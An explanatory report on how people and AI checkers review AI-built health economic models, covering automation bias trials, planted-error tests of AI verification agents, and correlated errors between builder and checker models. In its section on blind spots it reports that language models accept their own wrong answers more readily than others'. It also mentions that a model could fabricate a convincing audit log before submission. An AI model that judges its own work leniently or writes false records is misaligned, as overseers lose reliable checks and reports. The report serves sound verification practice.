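*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together decades of measurements showing that people write about 95–99% of formulas and lines of code correctly but are much worse at finding the remaining errors. The last two rows of the table come from an experiment Panko published in 1999 and are taken from the summary in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008).

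| What people inspected | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Text with simple spelling errors | 81% |
| Text with more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Software code, one inspector | 20–40% |
| Spreadsheets, nine experiments with over 1,000 people | 60% on average |
| Panko's 1999 spreadsheet, one inspector | 63% |
| Panko's 1999 spreadsheet, groups of three | 83% |

Some errors are far harder to find than others. In one experiment with 14 errors, more than 90% of experienced spreadsheet developers missed three of them, and more than 60% missed half. Over 40% missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to find because no cell looks wrong when, for example, the two-state model leaves out the cost of monitoring patients.

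Adding inspectors helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If three inspectors each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, of the errors. The groups found 83%, so their members probably did tend to miss the same ones. The earlier formula for errors left after review fits both figures if the inspectors could see 84% of the errors and each found 75% of those. A fourth inspector would then raise the total only to 84%. *Sarbanes-Oxley* suggests instead that larger groups would be worthwhile. Two measurements can't settle this, since other formulas would fit them equally well.

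The group's advantage doesn't seem to depend on discussion. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students each inspected a spreadsheet alone, and the researchers combined the results of every possible group of three. On average, the members of a group had together corrected 81% of the errors. Reviewers can therefore work separately and merge their lists, although a meeting may help them remove false alarms.

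Experience does surprisingly little to help reviewers find errors. Panko cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that qualified accountants found slightly more errors than business students. This evidence is weak, but it suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the subject over one who mainly knows Excel.

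A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how many errors remain because, Panko argues, people remember the errors they corrected but don't know how many they missed. When auditors and other specialists spent days inspecting each of 85 spreadsheets already in use, they found errors in 94% of them.

### When the reviewer sees a wrong answer first

The people in those experiments knew they were looking for errors. A reviewer of AI output may instead start from a fluent answer that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. The best recent experiments on this bias come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice on cases with known answers.

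*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

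Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The share of cases in which doctors put the right diagnosis first was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this, and the trained doctors still did worse with faulty advice.

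A warning can recover part of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two parts of the warning. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because it showed doctors which cases to examine, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

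Simply labelling something as AI-generated may change less about how people review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed Python code while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at those passages, up to 60% longer for a complex one. But their eyes moved through the code in steps of the same size, which suggests that they read it no more closely. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

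Citations can make reviewers more likely to accept an AI tool's wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, then showed them an AI tool's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the doctor's first answer was right and the tool's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

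These numbers are small, and the tool ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind current models. The finding still matters for decision models. Reviewers can easily check whether a number is in its source, but they have to interpret a paper to decide whether it supports the assumption that a drug works for life, and a real citation may persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

AI explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' *From Text to Trust* (2025), showing lay people all of GPT-4's analyses of another AI's advice did not significantly improve their decisions. Their decisions improved when an algorithm selected which analyses to show.

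Experts often resist bad advice from AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an image-reading AI. The AI showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* found that, in an intensive-care simulation, the clinical team would have stopped most unsafe suggestions.

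An intensive-care doctor may notice a dangerous treatment, but errors in a decision model often look plausible, like the ones researchers plant. For example, a yearly death probability of 0.1000 looks as reasonable as 0.1056. On the other hand, half the advice in the two trials with faulty recommendations was wrong, far more than a reviewer would expect from a good tool.

Rarer errors could make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI tool read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose tool was deliberately imperfect. If the same happens with decision models, less careful review will cancel some of the benefit of a more accurate language model.

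### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

Adding a person to an AI does not always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

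People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 55%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

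These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Newer evidence does not suggest that the problem is fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and found almost the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The loss estimate uses only the 171 of 1,955 results that included the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

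A recent medical trial shows that experts can fail to use good advice from an AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for real cases that generalists had sent to specialists. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but not as well as leading language models alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Including these would have made the combined plans better than either the doctors' or the AI's.

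The 2024 analysis does not show that human review of AI-built models does harm, because in more than 95% of the systems it covered, people saw the AI's input and made the final decision. A reviewer who decides whether a utility "looks plausible" is in much the same position, and may well overrule a number that was right. But a reviewer who recalculates the yearly probability of death and gets 0.1056 instead of 0.1000 has proved that the code is wrong, even if the language model is the better programmer.

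### A model that its analyst cannot explain

A company also has to defend its model, and when NICE asks why the model behaves as it does, an analyst who delegated the coding may not know. White, Shah and Milev call this "cognitive debt" in *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, where the model runs but the analyst cannot fully explain it or point to the evidence in the code.

Their case study, presented at ISPOR's European conference in November 2026, started from a validated Excel model of a metabolic disease. The model had ten health states for living patients. One analyst used a language model to rebuild it twice in R from the same specification and inputs. For one version, the analyst delegated the whole job to the language model in a single pass. For the other, the analyst specified and took responsibility for each component in turn. Panels of ten language models then graded the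 code and the analyst's answers to a quiz taken without looking at the code.

| | Built in modules | Delegated in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 99.5% | 86.9% |
| Analyst's understanding | 82.5% | 66% |
| Unverified claims about what the code did | 1 | 14 |
| Answers that restated the specification | 0 | 7 |

The two versions agreed to within 1% on incremental cost-effectiveness, so comparing their results would not have revealed the difference in understanding. Both differed from the Excel model by 5–8%, a gap White and colleagues attribute to choices made during coding. When the same analyst builds two versions with a language model from the same specification, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either matches the original.

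Suppose the specification for the two-state model says to halve the rate of death, but the code halves the probability. An analyst who relies on the specification without checking the code will give NICE a wrong answer.

The study is only an illustration, as White and colleagues acknowledge. It had a single analyst, who knew which version was which and may have learned from the first build while working on the second. Language models marked the quiz, and their grades may not match an expert's. But the result is plausible, because an analyst who specifies each component has to think about it. The abstract does not report how many hours either version took, so the time needed to gain the extra understanding is unknown.

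### Choices for whoever designs the review

Reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's. For a decision model, that could mean writing down the health states, the comparator and a rough ICER before opening the file. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether the order matters with trainee teachers in China, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI's recommendation was misleading, those who judged first gave the right answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first.

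When the recommendation was sound, the figures were 65.2% with judging first and 66.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the measured differences are accurate, judging first improves results overall when the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the loss with sound advice were three points instead of one, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 16% of the time.

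*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from having clinicians judge a case before the AI did. The 70 clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when a customised GPT-4 did, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, although going second helped clinicians choose the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored around 90% alone, so the clinicians had little bad advice to resist. Going first took them about a minute longer per case, though that difference was also uncertain.

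The clinicians had pasted their answers into the same conversation, and these also seemed to influence the AI's analysis, even though it had been instructed to work independently. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a language model should leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

An AI's list of problems can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with planted faults. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the faults on average, but developers who started from a GPT-4 review found a median of 50%, the same as those who started without one. Those given the review concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. A current model would find more of the faults, but showing its list only after the person has finished would still keep it from narrowing their search for the rest.

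Judging first takes the most work when a proper judgement means reading all the evidence, so it is best kept for choices that could change the decision, such as how long a treatment effect lasts. It doesn't guarantee that an expert's final judgement will be independent. Chanda's doctors had also answered first, and so had the analysts in Anthropic's farm experiment who later switched to their agent's preferred method.

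The person and the AI can also divide the work instead of both answering the same question. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments with some division of labour had better results, but the comparison was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the two-state model, a language model could search for utilities and write the tests, while a clinician decides whether the drug is likely to keep working after five years.

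Dividing the work also means that fewer people check each part. If three inspectors each take a third of a spreadsheet, every formula gets one inspector, and the detection rate may drop from the 83% Panko measured for groups to about 63%. The best division will change as language models improve, so teams have to keep measuring whether people or models do each part better.

White and colleagues advise inspecting the implementation as well as the result. They suggest checking whether the code enforces rules such as probabilities adding up to one, includes tests, traces its inputs to sources and matches its documentation. Their two builds gave nearly the same result but differed in code quality, which supports this advice.

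Expert review takes a lot of time. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends limiting an inspection to about two hours and 200 lines of code, because people find fewer errors when they read faster. At that pace, the 1,500-line program that Estima's tool wrote for NICE would need eight sessions, or up to 48 person-hours for a team of three. *Sarbanes-Oxley* says that inspectors must check every cell, whereas TECH-VER reserves line-by-line reading for the most important calculations. A reasonable compromise is for one person to read everything and three to read the calculations that most affect the ICER.

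Planting errors is the most direct way to learn whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose somebody plants ten errors in a model, and a reviewer finds six of them along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 9 / 0.6, or 15, real errors, and about six remain. This estimate is very rough because with only ten planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between 10 and 34 real errors.

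The medical trials planted errors to measure doctors' performance, so they do not show whether planting errors keeps people alert. It probably would if reviewers knew there might be planted errors and were told afterwards which ones they had missed. Someone has to invent realistic errors, list them and remove them all before submission. It is safer to plant them in a copy, because any left in the original by mistake would become real errors.

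Expert review does not help if the reviewer has no time to investigate or cannot refuse to approve the model. Reviewers may have incentives to accept an AI's work. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability, based on experiments with a fictional cancer patient harmed by her treatment. A modeller who rejects an AI's work and delays a submission may likewise have to justify the decision more than one who approves it.

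Reviewers with the authority to reject AI output will also sometimes reject output that is correct. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones. A team can limit the harm from mistaken rejections by asking reviewers for a reason that someone else can check, such as a failed test or a conflicting source. A reviewer who objects to a structural assumption may not have that kind of evidence, so someone other than the person who built the model should decide how to handle the objection.

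### Misses that more effort cannot prevent

More time and reviewers help only if a reviewer could have found the error with what was available. The two-state model can go wrong in ways that need quite different remedies.

| Error that the reviewer missed | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A formula refers to the wrong row | Read too quickly | More time or a second reader |
| The utility is from the wrong table | Trusted the citation | Open the source and judge it before seeing the AI's answer |
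| The code halves a probability instead of a rate | Did not know the rule | A reviewer who does, or a test |
| The drug's effect never ends, and no document mentions it | Nothing prompted the question | A specification template that asks |
| Companies published only the favourable trials | The evidence was not available | Unpublished results or new data |

The first two are failures of effort, which better working conditions can fix. But a reviewer who doesn't know the conversion rule won't catch the wrong conversion by rereading the line, and a second reviewer who doesn't know the rule won't catch it either.

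Expert review can only partly reduce the risk of omissions. A reviewer may know enough to notice that something is missing, but nothing on the page prompts them to think of it. Omissions are also common in AI output, and accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests of medical advice from AI systems. If someone lists what the decision model should contain before anyone opens it, reviewers can find some omissions by comparing the model with the list.

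A team can find out why reviewers missed an error by showing it to them. If a reviewer sees the mistake as soon as someone points to the line, more time or a second reader might have caught it. If the reviewer needs an explanation of the method, the team needs different expertise. If the reviewer would have needed a document that nobody had, inspecting the same file again will not help. For the selective publication in the last row, the 48 hours that a three-person inspection takes would be better spent trying to get the missing trial results.

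## Using AI to check AI-built models

An AI checker can review a whole decision model in minutes or hours, much faster than human inspectors can, so a team that uses language models to build a decision model has good reason to use them to check it too.

### How an AI checker works

In *Automated technical verification of health economic models using a generative AI agent*, Pandey, Kaur and Singh of the consultancy Pharmacoevidence describe one design that combines a language model with ordinary software. For an Excel workbook, the software lists every cell and formula and maps which cells feed into which. In the two-state model, this map would run from the hazard ratio to the yearly probability of death, then to life expectancy, the QALYs and costs, and finally the ICER. If the formula for the probability ignored the hazard ratio, the map would show no line from one to the other. For a model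 in R or Python, the software analyses and runs the code.

The checker then runs tests from TECH-VER and similar checklists, such as setting the hazard ratio to 1, and compares each result with the expected one. It produces a list of suspected faults, graded by severity, and a person decides which are real.

Much of this checking doesn't need a language model. If someone has specified that zero utilities should give zero QALYs, one line of ordinary code can check it. A language model is more useful for finding the right cells in an unfamiliar workbook and for reading formulas. For example, the standard tests miss code that halves the yearly probability of death instead of the rate, but a language model that reads the formula may recognise this as a common mistake.

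### NICE's checklist exercise

NICE tested automated checking in 2025 with Value Analytics Labs, whose tool had also rebuilt the lecanemab model. NICE staff had already built and checked the test case, an Excel model of two ways to manage asthma. When o4-mini assessed the results, the asthma model passed 12 of the checklist's 14 items, as it had in the human check. One item did not apply because the treatment had no adverse events, so Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues' *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* reports the result as 12 out of 13.

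The remaining item sets all utilities to zero, which should produce no QALYs. The person who set up the test had forgotten to reset the utilities that varied with age and sex, so o4-mini correctly reported a failure. The model passed after the set-up was corrected.

This is a good result, because o4-mini raised no false alarms and its one objection exposed a human mistake. But the model it checked had no known errors, so a program that answered "pass" every time would have agreed with the human check on all 13 items. Measuring how many errors a checker misses requires testing it on a model with known errors.

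### What checkers find when someone plants errors

Four abstracts from ISPOR's European conference in November 2026 report tests that used deliberately planted errors. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a real cancer model with about 91,000 formulas. They work for the consultancy Genesis Research Group, but they tested Claude Opus 4.8 with plain prompts rather than a product of their own. Pandey, Kaur and Singh planted 120 errors in 25 models to test their firm's checker.

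The other two studies, both by Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues, come from the consultancy ConnectHEOR, which also tested a checker it had developed. *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?* ran a timed contest between the checker, a general-purpose language model and two senior health economists. *Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?* then simulated an agency's first check of a breast cancer model submitted by a company.

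| Study | Checker | Planted errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues, one error per workbook | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58 of 72 (81%) | Not reported |
| Ribes and colleagues, all errors in one workbook | Claude Opus 4.8 | 33 of 72 (46%) | Not reported |
| Pandey, Kaur and Singh | Pharmacoevidence's agent | 88% of 120 | Not reported |
| Srivastava and colleagues, contest | ConnectHEOR's agent | 38 of 40 (95%) | 85% |
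| Srivastava and colleagues, contest | General-purpose language model | 18 of 40 (45%) | 31% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, contest | Two health economists | 22 of 40 (55%) | Not reported |
| Srivastava and colleagues, simulated submission | ConnectHEOR's agent | 39 of 40 (98%) | 94% |

*For Ribes and colleagues, an error counts as found if Claude flagged it in at least two of three rounds.*

The contest had a five-hour limit, and its organisers expected the economists to find more errors in the days that a manual check normally takes. Their 55% is still close to the 60% average in Panko's spreadsheet experiments. The general-purpose language model could read the workbooks but not run them, and it found only two of the ten logic errors that depended on recalculating the workbook, compared with five for the economists and nine for the agent. The results therefore partly reflect what software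 each side could use. A blinded panel scored the flags, which makes the scoring more credible, but ConnectHEOR both ran the contest and owns the winning product.

Pandey, Kaur and Singh report that checking took an expert 6.2 hours and the agent nine minutes. The nine minutes probably don't include the time someone still has to spend going through the agent's list. The agent did better on spreadsheets (91%) than on scripts (84%). It most often missed errors that required judgement about structure to find, such as an unsuitable extrapolation of survival or a badly specified comparator.

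In the study by Ribes and colleagues, Claude missed 14 errors when each workbook contained one error. All 14 were valid formulas that returned believable numbers. Some contained wrong values that could be detected only by checking the original source. Others had the wrong unit or label, or referred to the wrong cell. If someone enters a two-year risk of death of 36% as a yearly risk, nothing in the workbook is inconsistent with it.

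Repeating the check helped only a little. Claude found about 80% of the errors in each round. If it had missed errors at random, it would have found 99% of them (1 − 0.2³) over three rounds. It found 89%, and missed eight errors every time.

When all 72 errors were in one workbook, Claude found 46% of them in at least two rounds and 71% in at least one. The abstract does not explain the drop, but one error may have hidden another further down the same calculation, or Claude may have stopped searching once it had a long list. A team whose model has many errors should correct the ones the checker finds and then run it again, because a single pass may miss half of them.

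### Why most flags can be false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of errors a checker flags. Specificity is the share of correct items it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and it determines how much of their time reviewers spend on false alarms.

Suppose a model has 1,000 formulas and the checker has the 88% sensitivity and 96% specificity that Pandey, Kaur and Singh report. The table compares a test version full of planted errors with a more realistic model.

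| | 100 planted errors | 25 real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 88 | 22 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 3 |
| Correct formulas flagged | 36 | 39 |
| Correct formulas left alone | 864 | 936 |
| Sensitivity | 88 / 100 = 88% | 22 / 25 = 88% |
| Specificity | 864 / 900 = 96% | 936 / 975 = 96% |
| Precision | 88 / 124 = 71% | 22 / 61 = 36% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. Precision, the share of flags that are right, falls because there are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct formulas to flag by mistake. If the model had only five errors, about one flag in ten would be right. ConnectHEOR measured precision of 85% with 20 planted errors and 94% with 40, so users should expect lower precision on a model that colleagues have already corrected.

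The study by Ribes and colleagues shows the same effect. When one workbook contained all 72 errors, Claude found 51 across the three rounds and raised seven false alarms, a precision of 88%. When each workbook contained one error, a typical review flagged eight cells. If one of those was the planted error, precision was about 13%, although some of the other seven may have been real faults in the original model.

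Specificity is hard to interpret unless the researchers report what they counted. If each of 91,000 formulas counts as an item, a specificity of 96% means about 3,640 false alarms, whereas eight false alarms mean a specificity above 99.99%. The Pharmacoevidence abstract does not define its items. It also gives a false-positive rate of 6%, although a specificity of 96% implies 4% on the usual definition. The 6% may be the share of flags that were wrong.

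Low precision is tolerable when the list is short, because a reviewer can check eight cells quickly. The general-purpose language model in the contest would have given reviewers more work, since its 18 correct flags and 31% precision imply about 40 wrong ones, some of which cited nonexistent references. High precision can also be a problem if it leads reviewers to accept the list without checking. In ConnectHEOR's simulated submission, reviewers kept the agent's classification for 92% of flags, which could reflect either its accuracy or their automation bias.

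Testing a checker on errors that nobody planted avoids the problem of unrealistic numbers. In *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, Verhoek, Serip and Zhang did this at the drug company AstraZeneca by having a Claude agent check four industry models and comparing its reports with independent human checks. The agent raised every major and moderate fault that people had raised and 95% of the minor ones. Each model took 28 to 116 minutes and cost $1 to $15 to check. The agent also found faults that people had missed, such as impossible limits in a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. But the abstract does not give the number of faults or false alarms, and an error that both the agent and the people missed would not appear in the results.

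### Whether the checker shares the builder's blind spots

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so a model used to check a decision model may make the same mistakes as the one that built it. If the builder halves a probability because many scripts online do so, the checker may treat this as normal practice.

There is good evidence that language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Those models are old now, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent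 mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Multiple-choice questions give every model the same tempting wrong answers, which may exaggerate the overlap. Programming is a closer comparison. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents, testing them on a million cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures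 had been independent.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The sentence "The drug halves the death rate for five years" could cause a shared failure in the same way. If the builder and the checker both assume that patients stop taking the drug after year five, the checker will find nothing wrong.

A language model may also be especially lenient towards its own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers without being told the source. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it. Large current models probably do better, and reading a scan differs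 from reading a formula, but the effect appeared in all six models.

Seeded errors do not test for this problem, because they include only errors that somebody thought to plant. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss those that its own generator tends to make. It concludes that a test should use the generator's real errors, which the four seeded-error studies did not do.

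The project by Sarkar, Patel and Cook, which used the same language model for its building and checking agents, suggests what such a test might find. People still had to correct invalid references and misread inputs, which closely resemble the believable values that Opus 4.8 missed. Teams could measure the problem fairly easily by logging the errors that people find in AI-built models, putting those errors back into copies of the models and counting how many the checker catches.

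### Making the check more independent

Comparing several versions can still help when their errors overlap. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three of their versions, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same language model, that share was below 30%.

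The evidence for using a different language model as the checker is weaker than it first looks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, on the pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, compared with 57% for the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The study has a single author, and a program decided which errors each review had found, with no check by hand.

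Giving the AI checker new information should help more than switching to one from a different supplier. A checker that has the trial report can identify 36% as the two-year risk, whatever it learned in training. It can still misread the report, so it helps to ask a narrow question such as "What period does the 36% in this table cover?", because someone can compare the answer with the model. A broad question such as "Is this input right?" may lead the checker to repeat the builder's reasoning.

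Jin and colleagues found something similar with medical images. When a model answered a question again without seeing its first wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. The researchers then identified one visible detail on which two possible answers disagreed, and had the model look for that detail without knowing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones.

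Fixed tests offer a different kind of independence, because their results don't depend on how a language model interprets hazard ratios. Switching the two-state model from yearly to monthly cycles, for example, exposes the halved probability. A team could also expose it by using a different method, such as simulating individual times of death for 100,000 patients from the death rate and comparing their average survival with the model's, after allowing for the cycle length.

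Tests are not an independent check if the same language model writes both the code and the expected results. A language model that wrongly applies a hazard ratio to a probability would write a test that expects the wrong result, 0.10, and the faulty code would pass. A person should therefore write the expected results for the most important calculations, or take them from a published checklist. None of these checks helps with an ambiguous specification, because the tests and the second method rely on the same sentence.

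### Finding faults and judging quality

Some modelling choices, such as whether to use three health states or four, can't be checked against a source document or an expected result. AI checkers may be less reliable on these choices. Pharmacoevidence's agent was weakest on questions of structure, and the one planted error that ConnectHEOR's agent missed in the simulated submission required judging whether a result was plausible.

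The best direct measurement of such judgement comes from another field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Random guessing would get half of them right.

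Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the proposal an expert preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. Models that can find most of the planted errors in a 91,000-formula workbook are still poor at predicting which proposal an expert would prefer.

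Two of the weaknesses that Baig and colleagues identified would matter for decision models. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. A checker with the same bias might approve a decision model for following its specification closely, even when the specification was flawed.

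The human standard is also uncertain, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the researchers posted *TASTE*, objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

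Language models seem to be better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

An AI checker may be good at judging a survival curve that it can compare with a patient registry, but poor at judging whether a model needs more than three health states. Its answer to the second question can still give an expert points to consider. To decide how much weight to give that answer, a team can ask the checker several times to compare the three-state model with one that has more states, switching the order in which the two are described. If the checker's choice depends on the order, it is not evidence that either structure is better.

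## Recording, explaining and submitting the model

The working model that a company submits to NICE usually doesn't show what the company asked a language model to do, which alternatives it rejected or what its reviewers corrected. The company has to record these things as it works.

### What to keep

A basic record for the two-state model might look like this:

| Record | Example | What an outsider can check with it |
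|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Multiply the death rate by 0.5 in every future year" | Whether the code does what the team intended |
| Prompts and source files | Every instruction in full, and the trial report as the AI received it | Whether the AI had the right information |
| AI version and settings | The exact version, the date and the temperature | Whether a change of AI could explain a different result |
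| Frozen code | The script, with the versions of R and its packages | Whether it gives £25,764 |
| Log of assumptions | "Effect lasts for life. Rejected: five years with continued treatment, ICER £42,050" | Whether the choice was reasonable and how much it matters |
| Tests | "Switched to monthly cycles, yearly probability of death still 0.1056" | Whether the tests could have found the likely errors |
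| Human decisions | "Clinician chose lifelong effect on 3 March, before seeing the AI's draft" | Who decided, and what might have influenced them |

These records help people trace the cause of an error. Suppose the assessment group finds that the script halves the yearly probability of death. If the specification reads "halve the rate", the language model made a coding error, and the group should check its other formulas more closely. If it reads "halve the risk", the wording was ambiguous, and a second version built from it could easily have the same fault.

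The team should keep the exact prompts and files, because small differences in format can affect a model's answers. *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation* (Giabbanelli, 2026) describes a test in which Google's PaLM 62B had to work out whether two points in a network were connected. It was right 53.8% of the time when the prompt listed each point's neighbours, but only 19.8% when it listed the same connections as pairs. Newer models may be less sensitive than PaLM, which dates from 2022, but storing the originals takes little effort.

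The record should also include data sources that the team considered but later left out, as NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) recommend. If the team found two utility values and used the one that favours the drug, the assessment group would want to know about the other.

A team could also have a language model write a convincing log the night before submission. Version-control software, which saves each change with a date, makes this harder but not impossible.

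### Running the code again and generating it again

Anyone who runs the frozen script should get exactly £25,764, but the result can change if the software it runs on changes. In 2019, for example, version 3.6.0 of R changed how its random sampling function works. A model that uses this function to pick simulated patients can give different results in older and newer versions, even if the random number generator starts from the same point. NICE suggests supplying AI tools in a container, a package that includes the software a program needs, and this also works for the decision model.

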